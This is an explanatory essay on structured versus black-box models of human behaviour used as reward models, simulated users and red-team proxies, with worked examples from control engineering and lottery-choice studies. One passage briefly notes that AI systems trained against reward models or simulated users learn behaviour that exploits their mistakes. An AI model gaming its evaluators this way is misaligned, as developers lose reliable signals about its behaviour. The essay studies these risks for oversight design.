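# Structured and Black-Box Models of Human Behavior in AI Oversight Tools

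## Human models in oversight tools and the kinds of structure they have

A human model is any software component that predicts what a person would say, choose or do. AI developers build human models because real people are slow and expensive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) noted that a system that learns by trial and error may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and nobody can afford to pay people to judge all of it. Developers instead train a predictor on a limited number of human responses, or use a model already trained on a large amount of human writing, and it then answers in place of people. In the tools for training, testing and supervising AI systems, these predictors serve mainly as reward models, simulated users and red-team proxies.

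A reward model scores AI outputs as human judges would. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset of human judgments. Someone asks who the South African president is. One AI system answers "Jacob Zuma", another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change, and the person prefers the Ramaphosa answer. From many such choices, a reward model learns to give higher scores to the kinds of answers people prefer. Training then steers the AI system toward high scores, so the reward model's predictions determine what behaviour the system acquires. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors and about 33,000 prompts for the reward model, with four to nine answers to rank at a time. The last stage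 of training used scores from the reward model and no human labels.

A simulated user plays the human side of a conversation or task. For example, an airline can test a booking agent with a program that poses as a customer who needs to move a flight, will pay only a small fee, and mentions that limit only when asked. The airline then decides whether to let the agent serve real customers based on how it handles the simulated one. If the program reveals its limit in the first message, a mediocre agent will look good. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts this problem among simulator "shortcuts". *MUSE* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers also use simulated users to train agents and generate synthetic dialogues. Agents developed this way can learn habits from the simulator's quirks.

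A red-team proxy stands in for people who try to make an AI system misbehave. In the basic design of *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), one language model writes test questions, the target system answers them, and a classifier picks out the harmful answers. In *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), the attacking model rewrites its prompts in character, for instance as a political strategist or a yoga instructor. The decision at stake is usually whether to release the system. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 describes running a set of evaluations and then deciding to release the model with a particular set of safeguards. When automated attacks are part of the evidence for such a decision, an attack that the proxy never tries may go untested.

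### White, grey and black boxes

Engineers faced the same design problem long before reward models existed. In system identification, they build mathematical models of dynamic systems, such as motors or aircraft wings, from measured inputs and outputs. They classify these models by how much prior knowledge goes into their form. A white-box model takes its equations from known laws. A black-box model is a flexible general-purpose function, often a neural network, that the engineer tunes until its outputs match the measurements. A grey-box model combines the two. In the common version described in MathWorks' *Linear Grey-Box Models*, the engineer writes the equations and estimates the unknown parameters from data.

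*Nonlinear System Identification* (Schoukens and Ljung, 2019) extends this into a palette of models from "snow-white" to "pit-black". One of the grey types also applies well to people. Suppose an engineer tries to fit a linear model from voltage to temperature for an immersion heater in a tank of water. The model fails because the heating depends on power, which is proportional to the square of the voltage. Using the squared voltage as the input to the same kind of linear model fixes the problem. The engineer has used one piece of physics to choose the input and can estimate the rest of the model from data.

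A structured model of human behavior, which some writers call mechanistic or white-box, takes its form from a stated account of how people perceive, decide or act. It draws on psychology as a model of a physical system draws on physics. Psychology has few laws as dependable as those of electric circuits, so even the most explicit human model is still a hypothesis.

The meanings of the colour terms have also changed. Boos, Mälzer and colleagues observe in *An Engineer-Friendly Terminology of White, Black and Grey-Box Models* (2025) that "white" used to describe where a model's knowledge came from and now often means that a person can understand the model. A model can have one of these properties without the other. For example, a large physical simulation can be based entirely on known laws and still be too complicated for anyone to follow, while a decision tree learned only from data can be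 easy to read. The older sense is more useful for choosing a design because it describes where each part of the model comes from, but the builder still has to check readability separately.

### What structure is supposed to buy

Extrapolation means predicting under conditions unlike those in the training data. Schoukens and Ljung illustrate the difficulty by comparing a flat plane, which a few measured points determine everywhere, with a crumpled surface, where a few points give no information about the surface further out. They advise against extrapolating a nonlinear model unless physical insight supplies the shape. *Modelling of Networked Measuring Systems* (2023) gives the same warning in terms of learning theory, whose guarantees generally require training and test data from the same distribution.

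The conditions in which a model of human judgment is used can change in two basic ways. Suppose a company trains a reward model on contractors' judgments of short customer-service replies. Using it to score long legal memos would involve covariate shift, because the cases are different but the contractors would still respond to any given case as they did before. Using it to predict how customers in another country judge the original replies would involve conditional shift, because those customers find the tone too familiar and so respond differently to the same cases. A correct account of how the contractors judge could carry over to the memos. It would not help with the foreign customers unless it also covered how they differ from the contractors, and the company would probably have to ask them to find that out.

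A model is identifiable if data can single out one set of parameter values. Schoukens and Ljung give the example of an electric motor. The known physics involves the resistance of the winding, the friction, the inertia of the rotor and the magnetic field, but records of voltage and shaft angle determine only two combinations of these constants. Measuring for longer does not reveal their separate values. Human models have the same problem. A model of a rater might have one parameter for how much the rater cares about accuracy and another for how erratically the rater chooses. If only the ratio of the two affects the choices, a rater who cares little and chooses steadily can produce the same record as one who cares a lot and chooses erratically.

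Auditability is how far an outsider can inspect, test and contest the assumptions behind a model's predictions. Structure makes a model easier to audit when its parameters mean something. *Grey-box state-space identification of nonlinear mechanical vibrations* (2018) gives an example from machines, where the grey-box model's coefficients have physical meaning and the black-box model's have no direct interpretation. An auditor can dispute a stiffness value that looks too high, which is hard to do with an individual weight in a neural network.

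### A neural reward model is already a grey box

Most reward models rest on a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a score r and turns a pair of scores into the probability that a judge prefers one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.8. The gap is 1.2, and sigmoid(1.2) is about 0.77, so the model predicts that judges will pick A about 77 times in 100. Scores of 102.0 and 100.8 would give the same prediction. This is a simple example of an identifiability problem. As Liu, Shi and Sun note, comparisons can reveal only differences in reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats the reward model as a proxy and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute utility.

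Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made more probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the observed choice. In the example, the penalty is about 0.26 if the judge picks A and about 1.46 if the judge picks B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more. Statisticians call this logistic regression on score differences, and economists call it a binary logit model of choice, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out.

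In a current reward model the score r typically comes from a pretrained language model. The builders remove its output layer and attach one that produces a single number. No theory of human judgment shapes that network. The sigmoid is another matter, because it amounts to a set of claims about people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four:

- Preferences are transitive, so a judge who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
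- A single number captures everything that matters about an answer.
- The probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the two numbers.
- Comparisons are independent of one another, with no differences between annotators.

The formula also assumes that the order of the answers doesn't matter. It has no term for which answer the judge saw first, so it can't represent a habit of picking the one on the left. People built assumptions like these into the model, though real judges often violate them. A neural reward model is therefore a grey box rather than a black box, because it puts a score learned by a network inside an assumed choice rule.

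Christiano and colleagues made more assumptions about the judge when they trained reward models on people's choices between short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They assumed a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, because people make some mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. With that correction, the 77% above becomes about 74%, and the prediction cannot exceed 95%, however wide the gap in scores. They also added up the reward over each clip without weighting earlier or later moments. They noted that this could be read as assuming the judge is indifferent to when things happen. A builder could replace either assumption without redesigning the network.

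### Where the structure can sit

A modeller can use theory in four parts of a human model. The first is the inputs, as with the squared voltage for the heater. Human senses compress strong stimuli (Schoukens and Ljung mention the Weber-Fechner law for the eye and ear), so a modeller might feed in the logarithm of a waiting time instead of the raw minutes. The second is a hidden state that persists in the simulated person from one moment to the next, such as a goal, a memory or a level of annoyance. The third is the choice rule that turns scores or states into actions. The fourth is the parameters, which theory can confine to a range or fix outright, as with the 10% error rate.

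Four common ways to build a simulated user differ in how many of these places they fill:

| Simulated user | Inputs | Hidden state | Choice rule | Parameter limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-based simulator | Coded dialogue moves | A goal and a stack of pending moves | Take the top few moves | A handful of probabilities, set by hand or learned |
| Cognitive architecture built on a language model | What the simulated person notices | Memory, current interpretation, traits and moods | Explicit stages, with learned judgment inside them | Trait values and starting moods that the builder sets |
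| Language model fine-tuned on human logs | A user profile and the conversation so far | None stated | Learned | None from theory |
| Prompted persona | A description of traits and the conversation so far | None stated | Whatever the pretrained model produces | None |

The agenda-based simulator is the most transparent. Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues introduced it in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (2007), which includes a sample dialogue. The simulated user wants a bar in the centre of town that serves beer, and wants its name, address and phone number. The simulator turns each of these into a pending move, stacks the moves in order of priority and puts a goodbye at the bottom. The user opens by asking for a bar serving beer, but the dialogue system gets this wrong, offers a wine bar and asks about price. The simulator then adds an answer about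 price to the stack and places a correction about the beer above it. As a result, the user replies "No, beer please!" and answers the question about price in a later turn.

The number of moves the user takes off the stack in one turn is random and represents how much initiative the person shows. Almost everything else follows narrow rules. Each item in the system's message triggers exactly one new move, and the goal can change only in small steps, for instance when the user adds a requirement or stops caring about one. These restrictions leave so few parameters that a developer can set them by hand. Schatzmann and colleagues designed the model this way so that they could train a dialogue system before any dialogues existed to learn from. A companion paper, *Statistical User Simulation with a Hidden Agenda*, names training on real dialogues as the next step. In Schoukens and Ljung's palette,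 this model is "off-white" because its equations are fixed and some constants remain to be set. The 2026 system ARGUS is a darker grey. Zheng and colleagues keep the stack, but a language model decides when to add, remove or change an item, and a language model also writes the user's sentences.

A cognitive architecture divides mental processing into separate modules, such as perception, memory and action selection. In recent versions, such as the one *COGENT* (Chi, Davies and colleagues, 2026) describes, language models carry out much of the processing inside the modules. The connections between modules come from cognitive theory, while much of what happens inside each module comes from pretraining. The architecture therefore has a lot of structure but is not white-box as a whole.

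Fine-tuning on human logs leaves out explicit structure. Liu, Zhou and colleagues use a step they call role reversal, in which a model learns to predict the human's next message, rather than the assistant's reply, from a user profile and the conversation so far. Their full system adds further training, but this step alone contains no account of goals, memory or patience. Schoukens and Ljung caution that black-box models have a "curve-fitting flavor" and basically reflect the data behind them. Most of the modelling in this kind of simulator therefore consists of choosing the logs.

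A prompted persona contains no theory of behavior, though it can read like one. The ordinary-user personas of Deng and colleagues list details such as age, ethnicity, religion, political views and total wealth. The researchers call a persona a "latent" specification, from which the language model works out tone, motivation and circumstances as it writes. But the list doesn't specify how wealth or religion should change a person's third message after two refusals. Chi and colleagues raise the same objection to telling a model to "act frustrated". The model writes text that reports frustration, but nothing connects the report to what the simulated user does next. A mechanism would specify that connection, for example by adding 0.2 to a frustration level after each failed attempt and having the customer ask for a human agent once the level exceeds 0.5. Those invented numbers could easily be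 wrong, but a reviewer could see them, check them against real customers and change them.

Language models have been trained on a great deal of text about frustrated people, so a persona prompt may produce the right behaviour even though the builder never specified how frustration leads to giving up. That connection would then be somewhere in the network's weights, and the builder could adjust it only by rewording the prompt and observing the result. For an auditor, a persona prompt is therefore a black box, even though its inputs have descriptive labels.

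A builder or buyer has to decide, for each use, which parts of a human model theory should fix and which parts data should supply. Schoukens and Ljung warn that flaws in the assumed physics can corrupt the estimates of physical parameters, and a wrong theory of people can do the same to estimates of what people want. A model with no theory, however, has only its data to rely on when conditions change. Different uses also place different demands on the model. Training pushes an AI system toward whatever its reward model scores highly, including kinds of answers that no judge ever saw. A simulated airline customer mostly has to stay consistent about its goal and fee limit for twenty turns, while a red-team proxy is most valuable for the attacks that nobody has logged yet.

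## Deciding what the model must get right

No model of human behaviour reproduces everything people do, so its builder has to choose which parts to get right, based on what the tool is meant to assess. A simulated customer's spelling hardly matters when an airline is testing whether its booking agent applies the fare rules, but it may matter more than anything else when the airline is testing whether the agent copes with hurried typing.

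Markkula and Dogar (2022) argue in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving* that the more an interaction's success depends on some aspect of human behaviour, the more accurately that aspect needs to be modelled. They compare two kitchen robots. One made tea alongside a person who had to grasp quickly what the robot's arm was about to do, so a model of how people read robot motion helped. A model of the person's own arm movements would have made no difference, because people could handle their cups however they liked. The other robot unloaded a dish rack and handed the items to a person, so the useful model was one of the person's arm movements.

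Markkula and Dogar's driving examples show that the required accuracy can change within a single task. To imitate a human driver following another car, a model may only need to keep its speed and braking within typical human ranges. But if an automated vehicle uses the same model to predict the car in front, and the model never reacts late and brakes hard as real drivers sometimes do, the vehicle may not drive defensively enough. Markkula and Dogar suggest that adding these rare extremes to the model could be enough, without any theory of where drivers look. For merging into traffic, a model probably needs much more, including stable goals, signals of intention and some accommodation of other drivers. They present that list as a hypothesis that still needs experiments.

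A machine-learned model can be used instead of a mechanistic one if it captures the aspects of behaviour that affect the outcome, but it does not reveal which aspects those are. Until someone identifies them, nobody can know whether the model is fit for purpose, even if its overall fit is good. Drop, Pool and colleagues (2016), in *Constraints in Identification of Multi-Loop Feedforward Human Control Models*, fitted black-box models to a simulated person steering towards a moving target. The fits explained about 98% of the variation, yet standard selection criteria failed to rule out a response to the target that the simulated person did not have.

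Markkula and Dogar propose ablation as one remedy, which means removing or simplifying one assumption at a time and checking whether the outcome changes. This is easiest when the model has separate parts. With a black box, a tester can at least swap the whole model for another and repeat the test. If the verdict changes, it depends on something the two models do differently, and the tester needs real users to find out which model is right. An unchanged verdict is more reassuring, although two models can share the same mistake.

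### A release decision that depends on patience

A small calculation shows how to look for the parameters that matter. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, use a formula for the number of questions p that a simulated user answers before asking for the result:

P(p ≤ b) = (b/B)^α, for b = 1, 2, …, B

B is the maximum number of questions any user will answer, and a higher α means more patient users. With α = 1, every stopping point is equally likely. The researchers chose α = 1.5 as a reasonable intermediate value and did not estimate it from data.

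Suppose a travel company sets B at 10 and compares two booking assistants. The current one asks three questions and then makes the right booking 65% of the time. The new one asks six and gets 95% right. A customer who runs out of patience leaves without a booking, and the company will release the new assistant if it completes more correct bookings. The share of customers who answer all six questions is 1 − (5/10)^α, and the share who answer all three is 1 − (2/10)^α. Multiplying by the accuracies gives these results:

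| α | Average number of questions a customer will answer | Correct bookings, current assistant | Correct bookings, new assistant | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5.5 | 52% | 48% | Keep the current one |
| 1.5 | 6.5 | 59% | 61% | Release the new one |
| 2.0 | 7.2 | 62% | 71% | Release the new one |

The decision flips at an α of about 1.34. A difference of one question in average patience is enough to reverse it, and a builder who guesses might easily be off by that much.

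The model could include a second parameter, the share of customers who get called away before the first question. If it is 20%, both assistants lose a fifth of their bookings. At α = 1.5, the figures fall from 59% and 61% to 47% and 49%, and the new assistant still gets more bookings. No value below 100% changes the ranking, so the company can use a rough guess for this parameter and spend its money on measuring patience.

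That conclusion holds only for this decision rule. If the company instead required the new assistant to complete at least 60% of bookings, 61% would pass and 49% would fail, so the decision would depend on the share of customers called away. A sensitivity check has to use the rule that will decide the release.

### Four changes the model may face

A model that is accurate enough when tested can fail later because conditions have changed. Four kinds of change are worth considering separately because they call for different evidence.

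An airline might build a simulated customer from records of flight changes and then use it in tests involving lost-luggage claims. The same customers would be making new kinds of requests, which is called covariate shift. The airline needs reason to think that the factors behind the verdict, such as patience or honesty about costs, affect it in the same way for luggage claims.

**New people.** Suppose a bank models its simulated users on staff volunteers, then opens its assistant to the public. The public may respond differently to the same messages, which would be conditional shift. *AgentWorld* (2026), a testing system with adjustable personality traits, describes how a request to transfer $50 to a friend leads to different conversations and failures when the user is patient than when the user is impatient and sceptical. Testers can add patience as a trait and simulate many impatient users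 to look for weaknesses, but only data on the bank's actual customers can show how often those weaknesses will matter.

**A new AI system.** A shop's old refund agent approved nearly everything, so its logs contain few customers arguing with a refusal. The shop now wants to test a stricter agent, which will put the same customers in situations that the logs barely cover. This problem is called policy shift. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) shows mathematically that it can remain even when a simulator fits the old data perfectly. Some conclusions are less affected by a change of agent than others. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), a different agent changed how users behaved, but the ranking of simulators by realism stayed largely the same.

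The booking calculation ignored policy shift because it assumed the same α for both assistants' customers. Suppose the new assistant's questions are more tiresome, so that α is 1.5 with the current assistant and 1.2 with the new one. The new assistant then completes about 54% of bookings, compared with 59% for the current one, so the company should keep the current assistant.

Training an AI system against a reward model reinforces whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour that exploits the reward model's mistakes. The same can happen when developers train an AI system on the responses of simulated users.

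The clarifying-questions study is useful because the researchers also tested the trained assistant with people. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid some details and trained an assistant to recover them by questioning a simulated user. With a patient simulated user, recovery rose from 28% of the hidden details to 78%. The patience formula counts questions but not words, so it did not discourage long questions, and the trained assistant's questions were about 22 to 37 words longer. The extra length could have outweighed the benefit for real users, but in 456 sessions with 76 people, the trained assistant helped them match a picture more closely, with fewer questions and in less time overall.

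The people in that study could stop whenever they liked, and they stopped after fewer questions with the trained assistant. The formula could not have predicted this, because it draws a user's patience without regard to what the assistant asks. The omission did little harm for this training task, because users' patience made little difference to how well the assistant learned to ask questions. A version trained on impatient simulated users did no better with such users than the version trained on patient ones (66% of details recovered, compared with 69%). The travel company's release decision, by contrast, depended on users' patience.

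### When people adapt to the machine

Research on pilots offers a precise example of policy shift. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) quotes a 1930 British report, which warned that a pilot who flies one aircraft according to certain laws will change methods in another. Later experiments found that these changes follow a regular pattern.

In a typical experiment, a person watches an error on a screen and moves a stick to keep it near zero. With one kind of machine, the stick sets how fast the output moves, roughly as a steering wheel sets how fast a car's heading changes. Engineers write this machine as K/s, where K is a constant and 1/s stands for integrating the input, or adding it up over time. With another kind, written K/s² because it integrates the input twice, the stick sets the output's acceleration, as when someone turns a spacecraft with thrusters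 and nothing damps the motion.

People controlling K/s act almost like a simple amplifier. Their stick movements look like a scaled copy of the error a fraction of a second earlier. With K/s² they respond mainly to how fast the error is changing, and they take longer to do so. These are different behaviours, but the person and machine together look much the same in both cases. McRuer's crossover model describes the combination:

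Y_p(jω) · Y_c(jω) ≈ ω_c · e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

Y_p describes the person, Y_c the machine, and ω the frequency of a wave passing around the loop. Dividing by jω represents a single integration, and the exponential represents a delay of τ seconds. The crossover frequency ω_c is the frequency at which the loop leaves the wave's size unchanged. The formula is meant to hold only near that frequency.

The loop's stability depends on how late each correction arrives. Engineers measure this lag as an angle, with 360° for a full cycle. A correction that lags by 180° arrives half a cycle late and pushes the error further in the direction it is already going. The loop must therefore shrink any wave whose lag reaches 180°. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give this rule for the crossover model. One integration contributes 90° of lag at every frequency, and the delay contributes ωτ radians. The integration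 leaves 90°, or π/2 radians, for the delay, so the loop is stable if ω_c · τ is less than π/2.

McRuer and Krendel report a crossover frequency of 4.75 radians per second and a delay of 0.18 seconds for K/s, and 3.25 and 0.33 for K/s². Leaving out a small low-frequency correction, the lags at crossover are:

| Case | Lag from integration | Lag from delay | Total | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People controlling K/s | 90° | 49° | 139° | Yes |
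| People controlling K/s² | 90° | 61° | 151° | Yes |
| Amplifier model from K/s, moved to K/s² | 180° | 34° | 214° | No |

The last row shows the result of fitting a delayed amplifier to people controlling K/s and then using it to predict how they will control K/s². The row combines the old delay of 0.18 seconds with the new crossover frequency. The machine's two integrations alone lag by the full 180° at every frequency, so any delay takes the total over the limit, even with the amplifier turned down. The model therefore predicts swings that grow until the person loses control. Real people stay in control because they respond to the rate of change, which cancels one of the integrations. With the spacecraft, this means braking before it reaches the target.

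More data from K/s would not have exposed the mistake, because the amplifier model describes people well there. The crossover model does better because the regularity it describes is a property of the person and machine combined. An engineer given a new machine can use that regularity to work out what kind of response the person must supply. The exact numbers still have to come from experiments, because the delay and crossover frequency vary.

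The example also supports Markkula and Dogar's rule. Far from the crossover frequency, the details of a pilot's response usually have little effect on the whole system's behaviour. McRuer and Krendel found that pilots differ there in consistent ways, which they compare to personal style. Near crossover, they found that responses become tightly constrained when good performance requires it. Lu, in *Objective Evaluation of Human Manual Control Adaptation Boundaries Using a Cybernetic Approach*, likewise found that performance and behaviour are most sensitive to changes in the machine around crossover.

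### How far the example carries

The crossover model had favourable conditions, because the operators were well-trained, highly motivated men who gave the task their full attention and saw only an unpredictable error. Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2017), in *Manual Control Cybernetics*, say that accepted universal models exist only for this extremely simple kind of task, which they call "the exception" in manual control. Once people can see what is coming, as drivers can see a bend in the road, they can use several strategies, and there is no comparable rule.

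The model also describes people after they have adapted, and it is harder to predict when they will adapt. In *Using the Hess Adaptive Pilot Model for Modeling Human Operator's Control Adaptations*, Jakimovska, Pool and colleagues (2023) analyzed data from ten people whose machine switched between K/s and K/s² during the task. Their model starts adapting when errors become unusually large. It could reproduce the switch to the harder machine, K/s², for some participants, but it could not reproduce the switch back, because the easier machine produces no burst of errors to trigger adaptation.

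Conversation is much further from the laboratory tracking task. People adapt to an AI assistant by rephrasing, giving shorter answers, checking its work or giving up, and there may be no law that predicts the combined behavior of person and assistant as the crossover model does for tracking. A builder who expects the assistant to change therefore needs records of people using several assistants that differ in the relevant way, such as how often they refuse, or a small trial with the new assistant. The simulated user's behavior must also depend on the assistant's, for example by having its patience run out faster when the questions are long. Otherwise the simulated user has the same defect as the amplifier model, and tests with the old assistant may not reveal it.

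## Comparing theory-based and learned predictions of choices

Gambles are convenient for testing whether theory helps a model of human behavior extrapolate. A few numbers describe each gamble completely, and economists have well-developed theories of how people value gambles. Decades of experiments have also presented different gambles to different people in much the same format, so a researcher can fit a theory and a general-purpose learner to the same answers, then compare how well they predict answers from other experiments.

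In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025) compared theory-based and learned predictions of certainty equivalents. A certainty equivalent is the sure payment a person considers as good as a lottery ticket. For example, if $3 is the least cash someone would accept in place of a 50% chance of $10, their certainty equivalent is $3. The data came from 44 groups of participants in 14 published papers, and they treated each group as a separate domain. One paper supplied 30 of the groups, each from a different country.

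The comparison included two theories. Expected utility theory assumes that people weigh the value of each prize by its probability, and that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. In the version used here, one parameter, η, sets how quickly that value declines. Cumulative prospect theory also lets people treat losses differently from gains and misjudge probabilities, and has four parameters.

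The two black-box models, a random forest and kernel regression, contain no assumptions about risk. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts lotteries into groups with yes-or-no questions about prizes and probabilities, then predicts the average answer within each group. Kernel regression bases its prediction on the answers to similar lotteries.

### Accuracy at home and elsewhere

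When the training and test answers came from the same domain, each black box predicted choices more accurately than both theories in 38 of the 44 domains. The margins were small, with prospect theory's error on average 1.06 times the random forest's and expected utility's 1.21 times.

Andrews and colleagues then trained each method on one domain and tested it on another, for all 1,892 possible pairings. The table gives the range of errors, in dollars, after dropping the best 5% and worst 5% of pairings. The last column compares each method's error with its error after retraining on the new domain, at the 95th percentile.

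| Method | Error in a new domain | Error relative to retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 2.46 to 15.99 | 1.82 |
| Expected utility | 2.56 to 16.41 | 1.30 |
| Random forest | 2.71 to 31.39 | 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | 2.75 to 33.62 | 5.29 |

The methods' errors are almost equal at the low end, but at the high end the black boxes' errors are about twice as large. The forest beat prospect theory in about 35% of the pairings, but rarely by much, and in the worst pairing its error was more than 32 times as large as prospect theory's. The theories mainly protected against very bad predictions, and an average over all pairings could easily understate this benefit.

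### New people or new lotteries

The black boxes' main problem was probably not overfitting to particular groups of people. A flexible learner might pick up one group's habits, such as a dislike of certain digits, and wrongly apply them to the next group. The 30-country study allowed a test of this by training on one country and testing on another. This changed the people but kept the lotteries almost the same, since participants in 29 of the countries had valued the same 28 lotteries and those in the remaining country had valued 24 of them. If overfitting to groups had been the main problem, the black boxes should have done badly here too, but the methods' error ranges were now indistinguishable.

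Andrews and colleagues then divided the same data by lottery, pooling everyone's answers to the 24 lotteries that all the countries shared and treating each lottery as a domain. The theories outperformed the black boxes by even more than in the original comparison. Training on a single lottery put the black boxes at a severe disadvantage, because a forest trained that way can only predict that lottery's average answer. But the theories also did better when the training data covered three or five lotteries.

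Changing the country is a conditional shift, and changing the lottery is a covariate shift. The theories helped with new lotteries because they specify how a person's answers to different lotteries are related, but they don't specify how people in Peru differ from people in Poland.

A small example from the paper shows the difference. People in domain 1 value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. People in domain 2 value the same lottery at $4. Domain 3 has a new lottery, which pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise, and people there value it at $11. The training data consist of domain 1 alone, so a decision tree predicts $3 for every lottery. For expected utility, with prizes z₁ and z₂ and a probability p of winning z₁, the certainty equivalent CE satisfies:

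CE^(1−η) = p · z₁^(1−η) + (1 − p) · z₂^(1−η)

Domain 1 gives 3^(1−η) = 0.5 · 10^(1−η), so 1 − η = ln 0.5 / ln 0.3 ≈ 0.58 and η is about 0.42. Using 0.42 for the new lottery gives a prediction of $10.87. The paper prints η as 0.64, which would make the first lottery worth about $1.46 instead of $3, but this error doesn't affect the argument.

| Test | Observed value | Expected utility | Decision tree | Squared errors |
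|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain 2: new people, same lottery | $4 | $3 | $3 | 1 and 1 |
| Domain 3: new lottery | $11 | $10.87 | $3 | 0.02 and 64 |

The tree predicts a value of $3 for a lottery that never pays less than $10. Expected utility rules out this error because its formula always gives an amount between the two prizes. Any η of zero or more puts the prediction for domain 3 between $10 and $11, so the theory's success there comes almost entirely from the form of the equation rather than the estimate of η.

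The black boxes lack this kind of constraint. A random forest can only return averages of answers in its training data, so it can't predict a value above the highest of them. Kernel regression's predictions shrink towards zero for lotteries far from any training lottery. These limits matter most when the training data are narrow. In three of the 44 domains, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. The forest's error averaged about 5.5 times prospect theory's after training on one of those domains, and 1.4 times after training on any other.

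Training on more varied data can partly substitute for a theory. With three training domains instead of one, the forest's error range shrank considerably and the gap between the black boxes and the theories narrowed, although the theories still did better. A builder could also give the forest a little structure, for example by expressing every amount as a fraction of the larger prize so that predictions scale with the stakes. Andrews and colleagues left such hybrids for later work.

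Better transfer does not prove that people think as prospect theory describes. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, points out that the theory rules out little when lotteries have only two outcomes. It scores 0.28 on a scale where 0 means that a model can fit any pattern. Liang, who co-wrote the transfer study, says that more evidence is needed on how widely its result applies. Judging conversations differs greatly from choosing between lotteries, and no theory of such judgments has had comparable testing.

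### When data are plentiful

None of the 44 domains contained more than 66 different lotteries. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) gave machine learning much more data to learn from in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. Their online experiment, choices13k, covered more than 13,000 problems in which people chose between two gambles. The main analysis used 9,831 of them, over 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset.

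They trained a series of neural networks, each with fewer assumptions from theory than the last. Accuracy here means the share of new problems in which the model favoured the gamble that most people chose.

| Model | What the data determine | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neural expected utility | How people value each payoff | 81.4% |
| Neural prospect theory | How people value payoffs and how they weigh probabilities | 82.3% |
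| Mixture of theories | Two versions of each curve, and when to use which | 84.2% |
| Unconstrained network | Everything | 84.8% |

With enough data, learned curves predicted choices better than every formula theorists had proposed for expected utility and prospect theory. The unconstrained network did better still, mainly because it allowed the appeal of one gamble to depend on the other gamble on offer. On datasets the size of earlier experiments, however, the theorists' models tended to predict better.

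The mixture of theories was nearly as accurate as the unconstrained network and needed less data. It contains two curves for the value of money and two for the weight of probabilities, and a network blends them according to the problem. One value curve shows the familiar pattern of losses counting for more than gains. For an auditor, this model is much better than an unconstrained network, although the part that selects the curves is still a black box.

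In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) report that a deep network also predicted people's choices in strategic games better than leading theories did. Their data covered more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 two-player games.

Peterson and colleagues measured accuracy mainly on problems held out at random from the same experiment. This is a within-domain test, which the black boxes also won in the lottery study. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) tested accuracy outside the domain. They compared choices13k with CPC15, a set of 150 similar problems that students had answered in Israeli laboratories. They also included BEAST, a psychological model that its designers had fitted to the laboratory data. The errors below are mean squared errors,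 multiplied by 100, on problems the models had not trained on.

| Model | Error on laboratory choices | Error on online choices |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on laboratory data | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| Network trained on online data | 1.94 | 1.30 |
| BEAST, fitted to laboratory data | 0.98 | 2.53 |
| Laboratory network with added noise | 1.43 | 1.53 |

A model trained on a much larger dataset did not work on laboratory choices. BEAST predicted the online choices almost as badly as the laboratory network did, so having a theory did not help much either. This fits the result from the 30 countries, because the main difference between the datasets was how people responded.

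The clearest sign came from problems where one gamble is better than the other by any reasonable standard. In one example, the first gamble pays $12, $14 or $96 with probabilities of 5%, 5% and 90%, and the second pays $12, $90 or $96 with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 85%. Whatever amount a person hopes to win, the first gamble is at least as likely as the second to pay at least that much. The share of people choosing the better gamble in such problems was nearly always between 84% and 100% in the laboratory, but ranged from 62% to 97% online.

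Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online participants were answering more erratically, so they added two kinds of noise to the laboratory network. In their fitted model, 27.6% of online participants guess at random. For everyone else, the model multiplies the log odds of choosing a gamble by 0.62, which pulls the probability towards 50%. If the network predicts that 95% of laboratory participants will choose gamble A, this scaling lowers the prediction to about 86%, and including the guessers lowers it further to about 76%.

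Using these two numbers cut the error on online choices from 2.77 to 1.53, close to the 1.30 of the network trained on online data. Estimating them required online answers, so the repair still needed data on the new population. The result suggests that a builder with a good hypothesis about how two populations differ may need only a small sample. The hypothesis here could still be wrong, since nobody identified the individual participants assumed to be guessing.

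The laboratory choices may not be the better standard, because laboratory participants often fail attention checks too. A builder has to decide whose behaviour the model should predict, and in what state of mind. If a company trains a human model on answers from hurried online workers and tests it on more answers from the same workers, the model can score highly by reproducing the effects of their haste.

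### Putting a theory inside a learned model

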